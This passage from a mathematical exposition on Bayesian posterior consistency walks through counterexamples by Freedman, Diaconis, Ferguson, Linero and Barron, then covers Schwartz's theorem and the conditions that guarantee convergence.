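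The stick-breaking prior has full support, but it favors distributions with much lighter tails than θ's. After i uniform cuts, the expected length of the remaining stick is 2⁻ⁱ, whereas under θ the probability beyond face i is about 1/log i. Without φ this mismatch would do no harm, because every hypothesis would share it. But φ has the right tail and the wrong probabilities for the first three faces, so once it is included, the posterior weight on φ depends almost entirely on the tail.

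Diaconis and Freedman point out that such priors resemble the ones Harold Jeffreys recommended for testing hypotheses, which put a lump of probability on the hypothesis being tested and spread the rest over the alternatives. Here the test accepts φ with increasing confidence even though φ is false. The example requires the true distribution to have a tail so heavy that its mean and even its expected logarithm are infinite, so it isn't evidence that ordinary tests of this form go wrong, but it does show that a prior can fail without elaborate tuning.

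### Mixtures of Dirichlet processes

A mixture of finitely many consistent priors is always consistent. Its posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors of its components, and if all of these concentrate at the truth, so does the average. In the example above, one component is a point mass, which remains at φ whatever the data. A mixture of infinitely many components can fail even if each component is consistent, because the weights can keep shifting towards components that have not yet had enough data to converge.

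Freedman and Diaconis showed that this can happen with countable mixtures of Dirichlet processes. A Dirichlet process has a mean H, the prior guess at the distribution, and a concentration α, the number of observations that the guess is worth. After n throws, nᵢ of them on face i, its forecast for face i is

(αHᵢ + nᵢ)/(α + n).

If α is 1 million, the prior guess still has a weight of 99.9% after 1,000 throws, so the component acts almost like a point mass at H. For any fixed α, the data eventually outweigh the prior guess, but a mixture with arbitrarily large values of α always has some components that the data have hardly changed.

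They also proved that the mixture is consistent if all its concentrations stay below some bound A. The reason, from the formula above, is that in every component the forecast differs from the observed share nᵢ/n by at most A/(A + n), and the posterior standard deviation of θᵢ is at most 1/(2√(n + 1)). With A = 10 and n = 1,000, these limits are 0.010 and 0.016. They hold for all components at once, so the components' posterior weights do not matter. Linero notes that Freedman and Diaconis considered it straightforward to extend this result to continuous data.

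### Inconsistency for most pairs of truth and prior

In his second paper on the subject, published in 1965, Freedman dealt with the objection differently. He asked how common consistency is among all pairs of a truth and a prior, rather than constructing a prior for a given truth. Because there is no neutral measure of volume for such pairs, he used a topological notion of size.

A set is nowhere dense if every non-empty open set contains a non-empty open set disjoint from it. A line in the plane is an example. A meagre set, also called a set of the first category, is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. René Baire proved that a meagre set in a complete metric space cannot contain a non-empty open set, so topologists regard meagre sets as small. Freedman proved that, when both distributions and priors have the topology of weak convergence, the posterior is consistent only for a meagre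 set of pairs (θ, μ), where θ is the true distribution and μ is the prior.

The proof starts by showing that every prior is arbitrarily close to one that fails. Given any prior μ, we first replace it with a long finite list of distributions drawn from it, all with equal weight. In each distribution on the list, we set the probability of one very unlikely face to zero and rescale the rest. Finally, we move a billionth of the total weight to some distribution φ that gives every face positive probability. The new prior can be as close to μ as we like in the weak sense. But if the truth gives every face positive probability, every missing face eventually appears and rules out the distribution that lacks it. Once the whole list has been ruled out, the posterior probability of φ is exactly 1.

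Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, prove the remaining step in full. They take a countable list of targets φ₁, φ₂, … that comes arbitrarily close to every distribution. For a given target, a small ε and a number N, they consider the pairs (θ, μ) for which, when θ generates the data, the expected posterior probability of the target's ε-neighbourhood exceeds 1 − ε at some sample size above N. This set is open, because at a fixed sample size a slight change in the truth θ and the prior μ cannot make the expected value drop abruptly. It is also dense, because the failing priors of the previous paragraph occur near every prior. Its complement is therefore nowhere dense. There are countably many combinations of target, N and rational ε, so all pairs outside a meagre set satisfy the condition for every combination.

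For such a pair, the posterior is very likely to concentrate near φ₁ at some sample size, near φ₂ at some later one, and near each target repeatedly, so it does not settle even on a wrong answer. Kleijn writes that posteriors "placing and re-placing mass aimlessly, are the rule rather than the exception."

He also argues that the only justifiable conclusion is that a condition on the prior is missing. The proof supports this reading, because weak closeness between priors is a very lenient requirement. The failing prior can nearly match the original on every question about the first million faces and still rule out all but one of its hypotheses in the long run. The theorem therefore shows that a prior can fail even if it is close to a good one, so consistency has to be checked for each prior separately. It does not show that the priors people use are likely to fail.

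### A meagre set with probability one

Freedman's 1963 paper already contained a prior that gives positive probability to every open set but is consistent only at a meagre set of true distributions. By Doob's theorem, the prior gives this set probability one.

These two facts are compatible because topological size and probability measure different things, as a standard example on the interval from 0 to 1 shows. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be the rational numbers in the interval, and let C be the set that remains after removing an open interval of length ε/2ʲ around each qⱼ. The removed intervals have total length at most ε, so if ε = 0.01, a uniformly random number falls in C with probability at least 0.99. But C is nowhere dense, because every interval contains a rational number and a small open interval around it that misses C. Repeating this with ε = 0.001, 0.0001 and so on gives a sequence of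 nowhere dense sets whose union has length exactly 1. The remaining numbers have length zero but are topologically typical, because they are all the numbers outside a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

The same thing happens with dice. For each k, the dice whose faces all lie between 1 and k form a closed set, which is nowhere dense because giving face k + 1 a tiny probability takes any die out of the set. The set of all dice with finitely many faces is the union of these sets over k, so it is meagre, although a prior that mixes such dice gives it probability one.

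The stick-breaking prior with uniform cuts has this property too. Each cut lowers the logarithm of the remaining length by 1 on average, so by the law of large numbers, the probability that a die drawn from this prior gives to faces beyond i falls roughly as e⁻ⁱ. Dice with such thin tails form a meagre set, since every neighbourhood of every die contains dice with heavier tails. Doob's theorem thus guarantees consistency only on a meagre set. This prior is consistent at every truth, but proving that requires a different argument. Philosophers disagree over which notion of size should count when judging a Bayesian's confidence, and Gordon Belot's well-known criticism relies on the topological one.

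Huttegger and colleagues use the theory of computation to describe further where the exceptions lie. A parameter is Schnorr random for a prior if it avoids every null set that an algorithm can enclose in open sets whose prior probabilities are computable and shrink to zero at a known rate. The set of these parameters has prior probability one. For the infinite die and any computable prior, the posterior is consistent at all of them, in a slightly weaker sense that considers only neighbourhoods with a computable prior probability. But a distribution that a program can calculate to any accuracy is not Schnorr random unless the prior gives it positive probability. This applies to distributions that statisticians write down as formulas, such as the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. Every pair of true distribution and prior also has a computable pair near it for which consistency fails.

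### Priors that are consistent at every truth

Freedman's remedy was to restrict the assumptions about the tail by building the prior from independent cuts. Each cut Sᵢ must have a positive probability of falling in any given open interval between 0 and 1, and the cuts' expected values must sum to infinity. The cuts need not be uniform or have the same distribution.

The second condition ensures that the cuts use up the whole stick. The expected length left after k cuts is the product of 1 − E(Sᵢ) over those cuts, which tends to zero exactly when the sum of the expected values is infinite. If the expected values were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the stick would remain on average, and the probabilities of the faces would not add up to one.

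The reason that these priors are consistent lies in the product formula from the proof above. The likelihood of the data is

∏ᵢ Sᵢ^(nᵢ) (1 − Sᵢ)^(mᵢ),

where nᵢ is again the number of throws on face i and mᵢ the number above it. The factor for Sᵢ is the likelihood of a coin that lands heads nᵢ times and tails mᵢ times. Each throw that reaches face i or higher acts as one toss of this coin, with heads meaning that the throw stops at i. Since the cuts are independent under the prior, and the likelihood has a separate factor for each, they remain independent under the posterior. The infinite die thus breaks up into a sequence of unrelated coins.

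A coin's posterior is consistent at every truth in the support of its prior, and the first condition puts every chance of heads in the support. If the truth gives positive probability to faces from i upwards, the i-th coin is tossed infinitely often, and the posterior for Sᵢ concentrates at θᵢ/(θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁ + …). The probabilities of the first k faces depend continuously on the first k cuts, so they also converge to their true values. If the truth has a highest face, the cut for that face tends to 1, so the total probability of the faces above it tends to 0. The probabilities of the first k faces therefore converge for every k, which is enough for weak convergence on the integers.

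In the example with φ, suppose that 187 of 1,000 throws show face 1. Under the stick-breaking prior alone, the posterior for θ₁ has mean 0.188 and standard deviation 0.012, whether the largest throw was 10 or 5 trillion. Under the mixture, one enormous throw changes the probability of face 1, because only φ makes that throw credible and φ also fixes the probabilities of the first three faces. Fabius (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates*, used this difference to give an equivalent definition of tail-free priors. A prior is tail-free if, at each level of some sequence of ever finer partitions of the possible values, the posterior for the probabilities of the cells depends only on how many observations fell in each cell.

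Fabius used this to extend the remedy to observations anywhere between 0 and 1. One can split the interval into halves, then quarters, then eighths, and so on, dividing the probability of each cell between its two parts at random. The random divisions at different levels must be independent. At each level, every observation falls into one of finitely many cells, so Freedman's theorem for finitely many values applies, provided the true cell probabilities are in the support of the prior for that level. The cells shrink to points, so consistency at every level gives consistency in the sense of weak convergence.

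Dirichlet processes on the integers are tail-free. If the process has mean H and concentration α, the cut Sᵢ has a Beta distribution with parameters αHᵢ and α(Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ₊₂ + …). A single Dirichlet process is therefore consistent whatever the true distribution is, as long as H gives every face positive probability.

Fabius also found the large-sample shape of the posterior for a class of priors with Beta cuts that includes these processes and the uniform stick-breaking prior. The result applies to any sum Σaᵢθᵢ with bounded coefficients, such as the probability p of an even number. For large n, the posterior for p is approximately normal with variance p(1 − p)/n, the same as if we had recorded only whether each throw was even or odd.

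### Approximating any prior

Diaconis and Freedman observe that a Bayesian may have a reasonably clear opinion about some of the θᵢ but probably cannot quantify an opinion about all of them. Freedman's construction allows a Bayesian to specify the joint distribution of the first N probabilities in an essentially arbitrary way, including any dependence between them, and use independent cuts only for the rest of the stick. The posterior is then consistent at every truth if the joint distribution has full support. If it does not, mixing in a small amount of one that does makes the posterior consistent at every truth.

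It follows that any prior has consistent priors arbitrarily close to it. Weak convergence of priors on the infinite die only involves the joint distributions of finitely many faces. So one can keep a prior's joint distribution for the first N faces, divide the remaining probability among the later faces by independent cuts, and let N grow.

The 1965 proof found inconsistent priors arbitrarily close to any prior, so consistent and inconsistent priors are close together everywhere. A Bayesian may be unable to tell them apart for a long time. For example, we can repair the mixture of φ and the stick-breaking prior in this way with N = 1,000. Throws above 1,000 then affect the posterior for the first 1,000 probabilities only through how many there are, and the posterior must eventually move away from φ. But the stick-breaking half still has to estimate 1,000 separate cuts that φ already has almost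 exactly right. After 10,000 throws, this has lowered its marginal likelihood by more than the first three faces have raised it, so the repaired prior's posterior still strongly favours φ.

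## Priors chosen in good faith that converge to the wrong answer

Some priors that statisticians have proposed for ordinary problems produce posteriors that converge to the wrong answer, just as Freedman's 1963 construction does. The usual objection to Freedman's construction, that nobody would ever use such a prior, is fair but doesn't apply to these priors. Diaconis and Freedman point to examples of this objection in a 1983 volume edited by George Box, Tom Leonard and Chien-Fu Wu.

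If the true density is in the KL support of the prior, Schwartz's theorem guarantees that the posterior converges weakly to the truth, but convergence in the stricter Hellinger sense can still fail. In *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, Bariletto and Walker (2025) say they know of one example, which Andrew Barron constructed in 1988. Half of Barron's prior lies on a smooth family that includes the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1. The other half lies on jagged densities, which divide that interval into many tiny pieces and equal 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Some of these densities equal 2 at every observation so far, so their likelihood after n observations is 2ⁿ times that of the uniform density. If the truth is uniform, the posterior returns to the jagged densities again and again, although it is consistent at every other density in the model.

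Bariletto and Walker prove that such a failure requires a precise match between prior and likelihood, at least in models where the likelihood ratio per observation stays bounded. For some γ > 0 and infinitely many n, the densities whose likelihood exceeds that of the true density by a factor of about e^(γn) must have a prior probability of about e^(−γn). They conclude that only someone who knew the true density could build such a prior. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a theorem, though the lack of a second example supports it. It applies only when the true density is in the KL support, and the priors below fail at true densities outside it.

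### Data without ties

Under a Dirichlet process prior with prior guess H and concentration α, the observation that follows the first n is a fresh draw from H with probability α/(α + n), and otherwise exactly repeats an earlier observation. The model allows repeats because every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, with all its probability on a countable list of values. Exact measurements of a continuous quantity do not repeat, but with a fixed α the posterior still converges weakly to the truth, because the data eventually outweigh H.

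The posterior can converge to the wrong answer when the prior also contains a hypothesis under which the data would have no repeats. Thomas Ferguson, who introduced the Dirichlet process in 1973, gave a short example, which Linero cites from a 1992 survey by Ferguson, Phadia and Tiwari. Half of the prior probability goes to a Dirichlet process with mean H, and the other half to H itself. Suppose that H is the standard normal distribution and α = 1, but the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1.

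The first ten observations will lie around 3, where H has little probability. This does not count against H relative to the Dirichlet process, because the process also draws each new value from H. Both halves of the prior assign the ten values the same density, h(x₁)h(x₂)…h(x₁₀), except that the Dirichlet half multiplies it by the probability of ten different values in a row:

1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/10 = 1/3,628,800.

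The posterior odds in favour of H are therefore 3.6 million to 1 after ten observations, and n! to 1 after n. The posterior converges to H for every continuous true distribution on the line, whereas Freedman and Diaconis's 1983 mixture of a point mass and a stick-breaking prior failed only when the true distribution had an extremely heavy tail.

A single exact repeat would reverse the result, because H gives repeats probability zero. If an instrument rounds these measurements to two decimals, a repeat is more likely than not by about the 23rd observation. Once one occurs, the posterior moves entirely to the Dirichlet half, so whether the forecast is badly wrong or reasonable depends on how many decimals are recorded.

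### A prior on the concentration

A point mass on H acts like a Dirichlet process with infinite α, but Linero shows that keeping α finite is not enough to avoid the problem. In the example, α is unknown and has its own prior. An analyst who is unsure how much weight to give the prior guess may well want to estimate α from the data in this way.

Given α, the probability that N observations all differ is

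L(α) = ∏ α/(α + j), with j running from 0 to N − 1.

Continuous data affect the posterior for α only through this factor, which increases with α. Writing α = tN and replacing the sum of logarithms by an integral gives, for large N,

(1/N) log L ≈ −∫₀¹ log(1 + x/t) dx = 1 − (1 + t) log(1 + 1/t).

The slope of this expression in t is 1/t − log(1 + 1/t). An exponential prior with density ce^(−cα) adds −cNt to the log posterior, which is a slope of −c after division by N. The posterior density peaks where the two slopes cancel:

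1/t − log(1 + 1/t) = c.

The left side falls steadily from infinity to zero as t increases, so there is exactly one solution. The log posterior is approximately N times a fixed concave function with its peak at this t, and the posterior probability outside any interval around the peak therefore shrinks exponentially. The forecast gives H the weight α/(α + N) = t/(1 + t). If P₀ is the true distribution, the posterior converges to

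(P₀ + tH)/(1 + t).

For c = 1, the solution is t ≈ 0.466, so the weight on H tends to about 32%. In the example with the two normal distributions, only 0.13% of the observations are negative, but the predictive probability that the next observation is negative tends to 16%. The limiting weight on H is 7% if the prior mean of α is 0.1, and 66% if the prior mean is 10.

With c = 1, the guess has the weight of about one observation under the prior. After a million observations, it has the weight of about 466,000 under the posterior. The prior probability of an α that large is e^(−466,000). But the probability of a million observations all being different is about e^(−680,000) at that α, compared with e^(−12.8 million) at α = 1, and this difference far outweighs the low prior probability.

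The likelihood L always increases with α, so the outcome depends on how fast the prior's tail decays. A half-normal prior, which is a normal density restricted to positive values, has a log density that falls like −α²/(2σ²), with slope −α/σ². When α is much smaller than N, the slope of log L is about N/α. The two slopes cancel at α ≈ σ√N, so the weight on H tends to zero. A half-Cauchy density falls only like 1/α², so its log density has slope −2/α. When α is much larger than N, the slope of log L is about N²/(2α²). These slopes cancel at α ≈ N²/4, so the posterior converges to H itself.

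| Prior on α, with scale 1 | Most probable α after 100 observations | Most probable α after 10,000 | Limiting weight on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 9 | 98 | 0 |
| Exponential | 46 | 4,660 | 32% |
| Half-Cauchy | 2,400 | 25 million | 100% |

An analyst who thinks α is probably around 1 could choose any of these three priors, which differ mainly at values of α that the analyst would hardly have considered. Linero's theorem also covers other priors, and the result depends on their tails. A gamma prior has an exponential tail, so it leads to a mixture of P₀ and H that depends on the prior only through its rate parameter. Bounding the concentration α is the extreme case of a light tail, and Freedman and Diaconis showed that it is safe.

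Even the half-normal prior performs poorly in the example. After 10,000 observations, the forecast probability of a negative value is about 0.62%, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, so the true value of 0.13% is six standard deviations away. The posterior is consistent, but its error shrinks no faster than its standard deviation, which therefore remains a misleading measure of uncertainty.

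Linero came across this mistake as a reviewer. The analyst had several groups of data, each with its own unknown distribution, and wanted to express ignorance about α, the weight of a shared prior guess. Learning α from the data looks like a natural extension of hierarchical models for group means, where statisticians routinely and successfully learn how far to pull each group towards a common value.

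Linero suggests choosing α by how well the resulting model predicts held-out observations. That criterion penalises weight on a wrong H, whereas the posterior for α depends on the data only through the number of distinct values. Another option is a Dirichlet process mixture, which replaces each value drawn from the process with a smooth density centred on it. This removes the inconsistency caused by the prior's expectation of repeated values, because the mixture doesn't require repeats in the data.

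In such mixtures, which statisticians use to count clusters, a prior on α can correct a different failure. Miller and Harrison showed in 2013 that the count can be wrong when α is fixed. In their model with normal components, the posterior probability of a single cluster does not converge to 1 when all observations equal the same constant. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) proves that a suitable prior on α restores consistency in this example, with the posterior for α converging to zero. Whether to learn α therefore depends on whether repeats occur in the data or among unobserved cluster labels.

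The two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process, also known as the Pitman–Yor process, is a popular generalisation of the Dirichlet process that is inconsistent on continuous data even without a prior on its parameters. It adds a discount d between 0 and 1, and each new distinct value moves weight d from that value to H. After n observations that all differ, the weight on H is (α + nd)/(α + n), which tends to d. *Large sample asymptotics for the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process* (James, 2008) proves that the posterior converges to dH + (1 − d)P₀, and judges it perhaps unwise to use this prior directly for an unknown distribution. If P₀ is discrete and the number of distinct values grows more slowly than n, the posterior is consistent. James also notes that the process remains suitable as a component of smooth mixtures.

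### A centre of symmetry

Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example concerns estimating a single number, θ, rather than a whole distribution as in the previous examples. Each observation is Xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. In 1979 Dalal proposed a Dirichlet process prior for the error distribution, made symmetric by averaging each draw with its mirror image. Diaconis and Freedman give θ a standard normal prior and take the base distribution H of the Dirichlet process to be the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). Their technical companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986), calls settings of this kind "relatively natural".

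The absence of ties matters here too. For almost any candidate θ, the implied errors Xᵢ − θ all differ in size, so the model treats each of them as a fresh draw from the Cauchy distribution. One part of the posterior for θ is therefore proportional to

(prior density of θ) × ∏ 1/(1 + (Xᵢ − θ)²),

which is exactly what a Bayesian would compute who was certain that the errors were Cauchy. The other part lies on the midpoints between pairs of observations. If θ is such a midpoint, two errors have the same size and opposite signs, which the symmetric model counts as a tie. For the error distributions in the counterexample, the first part dominates, and the flexible prior on the errors has no effect.

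By the law of large numbers, the product is roughly e^(−nC(θ)), where C(θ) is the expected value of log(1 + (X − θ)²) under the true distribution. The posterior concentrates where C is smallest. Suppose that the true θ is 0 and, as an approximation, that the errors are −a or +a with equal probability. Then

2C(θ) = log[(1 + (a − θ)²)(1 + (a + θ)²)] = log[1 + 2a² + 2θ² + (a² − θ²)²].

Differentiating the expression in square brackets with respect to θ² gives 2 − 2(a² − θ²), which is zero when θ² = a² − 1. So if a > 1, C has its minima at ±γ with

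γ = √(a² − 1),

and a local maximum at the true value 0. For a = 2, the minima are at ±1.73. Each observation favours these values over 0 by an average factor of 1.25, which compounds to about 5 billion after 100 observations.

The posterior usually concentrates near one of the two minima. An observation at +2 multiplies the odds of +1.73 against −1.73 by (2 + √3)², or 13.9, and an observation at −2 divides them by the same factor. After 100 observations, a typical surplus of ten on one side gives odds of about 270 billion to 1 for the minimum on that side. The surplus changes sign infinitely often as the data accumulate, so the estimate keeps moving between the two wrong values. For a large sample, it is close to each of them with probability near one half.

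The two-point distribution serves only to locate the minima. Data that took only two values would be full of ties, and the product formula would not apply. Diaconis and Freedman therefore smooth the distribution into a density with three peaks, the highest at 0. For example, we can put 47.5% of the probability in a narrow hump around each of −2 and +2, and the remaining 5% in a spike at 0. If the spike is twenty times narrower than the humps, it is the highest point of the density, but it contains too little probability to attract the posterior. The minima of C move only from ±1.73 to about ±1.67. Diaconis and Freedman's density can be infinitely differentiable and zero outside a bounded interval, so the failure does not come from a lack of smoothness or heavy tails in the true distribution.

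Simple methods work well on this problem. With the three-peaked density above, the average of 10,000 observations has a typical error of 0.02. The median also converges to 0.

### How far the objections reach

Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate is consistent if the true error density has a single peak, so the failure requires a density with more than one. The function log(1 + (x − θ)²) is smallest at x = θ and increases on both sides, so its average under a symmetric, single-peaked density is smallest when θ is at the peak. A statistician who is confident that the errors have one peak can therefore use Dalal's prior safely. But this adds an assumption about the shape of the error density, and nonparametric priors are appealing because they seem to avoid such assumptions.

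Replacing the Cauchy distribution with a normal one also helps. C(θ) is then half the expected squared distance from θ plus a constant, so its minimum is at the true centre. More generally, if the logarithm of H's density is concave, the estimate is consistent for every symmetric density in their setting. (The paper has "convex", but no density on the whole line has a convex logarithm.) Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal, all fail as the Cauchy does. Hani Doss found broadly similar behaviour for tail-free priors on the errors, so the problem is not confined to Dirichlet processes.

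Yao (2019), in the blog post *The second coming of Cauchy*, questions whether the normal version gives the better answer. If the data form two clumps, a single normal curve centred between them describes hardly any of the data, and a posterior near one of the clumps may be more useful. This is a good argument when θ is meant to describe where the data are, but in Dalal's model θ is by definition the centre of symmetry, and a posterior with nearly all its mass near 1.73 is wrong about that centre.

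Other critics objected that the three-peaked density is not in the "support" of the Dirichlet process, which draws only discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman answer that, technically, the support does contain the density, because every open set of distributions has positive prior probability. They add that a Dirichlet process gives probability zero to every particular distribution, so after any failure one can find some property that separates the true distribution from a set of prior probability one.

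This is a fair warning against explaining failures away after the fact, but discreteness is not an arbitrary property here. Anyone could have noticed in advance that continuous measurements do not repeat, and the lack of repeats causes the failure in this example and in those of Ferguson, Linero and James. The critics have identified a real cause, but the failure still counts against the prior, because statisticians proposed it for continuous data.

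Natural priors often give consistent estimates. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* shows that conventional hierarchical normal priors are consistent when the data are i.i.d. normal, whereas flat priors usually are not. The same authors had earlier found natural priors generally consistent for regression with binary outcomes, but with exceptions that at first "seemed quite mysterious" to them.

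To catch such exceptions in advance, Diaconis and Freedman recommend a "what if" method, developed from a 1950 idea of I. J. Good's. After choosing a prior, one invents data sets, computes the posterior for each, and judges whether it is reasonable given the data. Dalal's prior would visibly fail this check on data from the three-peaked density. To find the most informative data sets, they calculate how much a small change in the prior can change the posterior. The effect is largest when the best-fitting hypothesis gives the data a far higher probability than hypotheses do on average under the prior. For a normal mean, this happens when the observations are far from the prior mean. The method works only if someone thinks of the troublesome data, and a person who assumes single-peaked errors might never try data with three peaks.

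A more radical proposal changes the updating rule. The ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over hypotheses that minimises

n × (average loss under Q) + (KL divergence from Q to the prior),

where the loss of a hypothesis is its negative log likelihood per observation. The KL term can be infinite, so a badly chosen prior can keep Q away from the truth however large n becomes. Generalised variational inference allows other penalties. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, study penalties that never exceed some bound M. One example is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event and is never more than 1. The average loss under Q is then within M/n of the smallest possible loss, whatever the prior.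 With total variation and 100 observations, the gap is at most 0.01.

Mildner and colleagues apply this method to Diaconis and Freedman's location problem and state that the new posterior concentrates at the true centre for suitable bounded penalties. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that a negative log density cannot be negative. A uniform density on an interval of length 0.01 equals 100 there, so its negative logarithm is −4.6. For any candidate θ, a symmetric error density with narrow enough spikes at every Xᵢ − θ and at their mirror images makes the likelihood as large as we like. The loss then has no minimum, and the wrong centres fit as well as the right one. A bounded penalty cannot exclude these densities, because the gain in fit can always exceed M. The method can restore consistency only if the model restricts the error densities, for instance by limiting how steep they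 can be.

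## Conditions that guarantee convergence at a given true distribution

Doob's theorem does not determine whether a particular true distribution is one of the exceptions. *On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) gave conditions that a statistician can check for a particular true distribution, and many later consistency theorems follow the outline of its proof.

### Schwartz's theorem

Let p₀ be the true density and U a neighbourhood of it. The posterior probability of U tends to 1 with probability one under two conditions:

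- The truth is in the KL support of the prior, so every KL neighbourhood of p₀ has positive prior probability.
- Some statistical test can tell p₀ from the hypotheses outside U. Its probability of a wrong verdict must tend to zero as n grows, both when p₀ is true and in the worst case over all hypotheses outside U.

If such a test exists, there is one whose error probability falls exponentially with the number of observations. Suppose a test on k observations is wrong with probability at most 1/8, whichever hypothesis is true. We can apply it to m separate blocks of k observations and take the majority verdict, which is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.28m). With 75 blocks, this bound is less than one in a billion.

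For the proof, let Rₙ(p) be the likelihood ratio ∏ p(Xᵢ)/p₀(Xᵢ) and let Π be the prior. By Bayes' rule,

posterior probability outside U = ∫_(outside U) Rₙ(p) dΠ(p) ÷ ∫ Rₙ(p) dΠ(p).

The KL condition keeps the denominator from shrinking exponentially. If p is within KL divergence ε of the truth, then (1/n) log Rₙ(p) converges to a limit no lower than −ε by the law of large numbers. The hypotheses this close to the truth have positive prior probability for every ε > 0. So for every c > 0, the denominator exceeds e^(−cn) from some sample size on.

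The test makes the numerator shrink exponentially. Multiplying the probability of a sample under p₀ by Rₙ(p) gives its probability under p, so the expected value of Rₙ(p) under p₀, counting only samples for which the test favours p₀, is the probability that the test wrongly favours p₀ when p is true. This is at most e^(−bn) for some b > 0, and the average over the prior has the same bound. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the test favours p₀ and the numerator exceeds e^(−bn/2) is at most e^(−bn/2). These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one this happens only finitely often. The test also wrongly rejects p₀ only finitely often. Taking c below b/2 makes the ratio tend to zero.

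The prior probability of the KL neighbourhoods affects the speed of convergence but not the limit. A prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ makes the denominator smaller by a factor of e²³⁰. If the ratio falls by a factor of e^(0.01) per observation, offsetting this takes about 23,000 observations.

### Weak neighbourhoods and the priors that fail

Suitable tests always exist for weak neighbourhoods, and *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* constructs them from sample averages. Let g be a continuous function with values between 0 and 1, and let U contain the hypotheses under which the mean of g is less than ε above its mean under p₀. The test rejects p₀ if the sample average of g is more than ε/2 above its mean under p₀. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded variables is far from its mean, both error probabilities are at most e^(−nε²/2).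 For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.7% after 1,000 observations and about one in 70 billion after 5,000.

Every weak neighbourhood of p₀ contains an intersection of finitely many sets like U. The posterior probability outside the neighbourhood is at most the sum of the posterior probabilities outside these sets, so it also tends to zero. KL support alone therefore gives weak consistency. If the data are integers, it also gives Hellinger consistency, because weak and Hellinger convergence are equivalent for distributions on the integers.

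The priors whose posteriors converge to the wrong answer violate the KL condition. In Freedman's construction with the wrong geometric distribution, every truncated copy of the truth has infinite KL divergence from it. In Freedman and Diaconis's mixture, the extra hypothesis φ has a divergence of 0.52, and almost every distribution from the stick-breaking half has infinite divergence because its tail is too thin. The discrete distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process all have infinite divergence from a continuous truth. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) explains the failure in Diaconis and Freedman's location example the same way.

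KL support is not necessary for consistency, however. A single Dirichlet process is weakly consistent for continuous data, and the stick-breaking prior is consistent even at truths with very heavy tails. Schwartz proved another theorem that covers some truths outside the KL support. It concerns the hypotheses within total variation distance εₙ of the truth, where nεₙ tends to zero, so they are hard to distinguish from the truth with n observations. If the tests exist and the nth root of the prior probability of these hypotheses tends to 1, the posterior converges in probability. It converges with probability one if εₙ also shrinks somewhat faster than 1/n².

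We can apply this theorem to the prior that uses only dice with finitely many faces. Suppose it gives dice with k faces a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ, spread uniformly, and the true probability of face i is 2⁻ⁱ. Cutting off the true distribution after 3 log₂ n faces changes it by about n⁻³. The prior probability of dice this close to the truth falls roughly like exp(−C(log n)²) for some constant C, so its nth root tends to 1. The posterior is therefore consistent at this truth, although the prior gives probability zero to every die with infinitely many faces. In Freedman's construction, the copies close enough to the truth have a combined weight of about exp(−n^2.4), whose nth root tends to zero.

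### Densities that follow the data too closely

No test can separate the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1 from all densities at some fixed Hellinger distance from it. A jagged density like those in Barron's counterexample, which equals 2 on a random half of 2 million equal cells and 0 on the rest, is at a Hellinger distance of 0.77 from the uniform one. Among 100 observations from it, the chance that any two share a cell is only about 0.5%. If none do, the sample looks exactly like a uniform one to someone who does not know which cells were chosen. The two error probabilities of any test based on 100 observations therefore add up to at least 99.5% in the worst case, and finer cells bring the total closer to 100%.

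Barron and colleagues work out the counterexample in full. The data are uniform, and the smooth half of the prior lies on the densities

f_θ(x) = exp(−θ + √(2θ) Φ⁻¹(x)), with 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The prior density of θ is proportional to e^(−1/θ). The KL divergence from the uniform density to f_θ is θ, so the uniform density is in the KL support. But values of θ near zero have very little prior probability.

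Each density in the jagged half has 2N² cells, where N is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Level N has total weight 0.30/N², shared equally among all ways of choosing N² of the cells. If N is at least n, a fraction of roughly 2⁻ⁿ of these densities equal 2 at all n observations, which nearly cancels their likelihood advantage of 2ⁿ. Together, the levels from n onwards contribute at least about 1/(4n) to the integral of Rₙ.

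The contribution of the smooth half depends on the sum of the Φ⁻¹(Xᵢ), which is a random walk with standard normal steps. When this sum is zero or negative, the contribution is at most

3.4 × ∫₀¹ exp(−1/θ − nθ) dθ ≤ 3.4 e^(−2√n),

because 1/θ + nθ is never below 2√n. For n = 100, this is 7 × 10⁻⁹, against at least 0.0025 for the jagged half. The posterior odds in favour of the jagged densities are therefore more than 300,000 to 1.

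A random walk is negative at infinitely many times, so Barron and colleagues conclude that the posterior probability of the jagged densities repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1. In fact it converges to 1. A positive sum increases the smooth half's contribution, but by the law of the iterated logarithm the sum grows only slightly faster than √n. If we weaken the exponential factor to e^(−√(2n)), the sum multiplies the contribution by at most a power of log n, and the weakened factor still shrinks much faster than 1/n.

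The posterior remains weakly consistent. Its mass moves to densities with ever finer jags, which give almost the right probability to any fixed interval but have the wrong shape. KL support only ensures that the denominator does not shrink exponentially, and here the numerator does not shrink exponentially either.

### Entropy and summable prior masses

To exclude such cases, Barron and colleagues add a condition on how much prior probability lies on complicated sets of densities. An upper bracket for a density is a function that is nowhere below it and whose integral is at most 1 + δ. For every Hellinger distance ε, there must be sets F₁, F₂, … of densities such that, for all large n,

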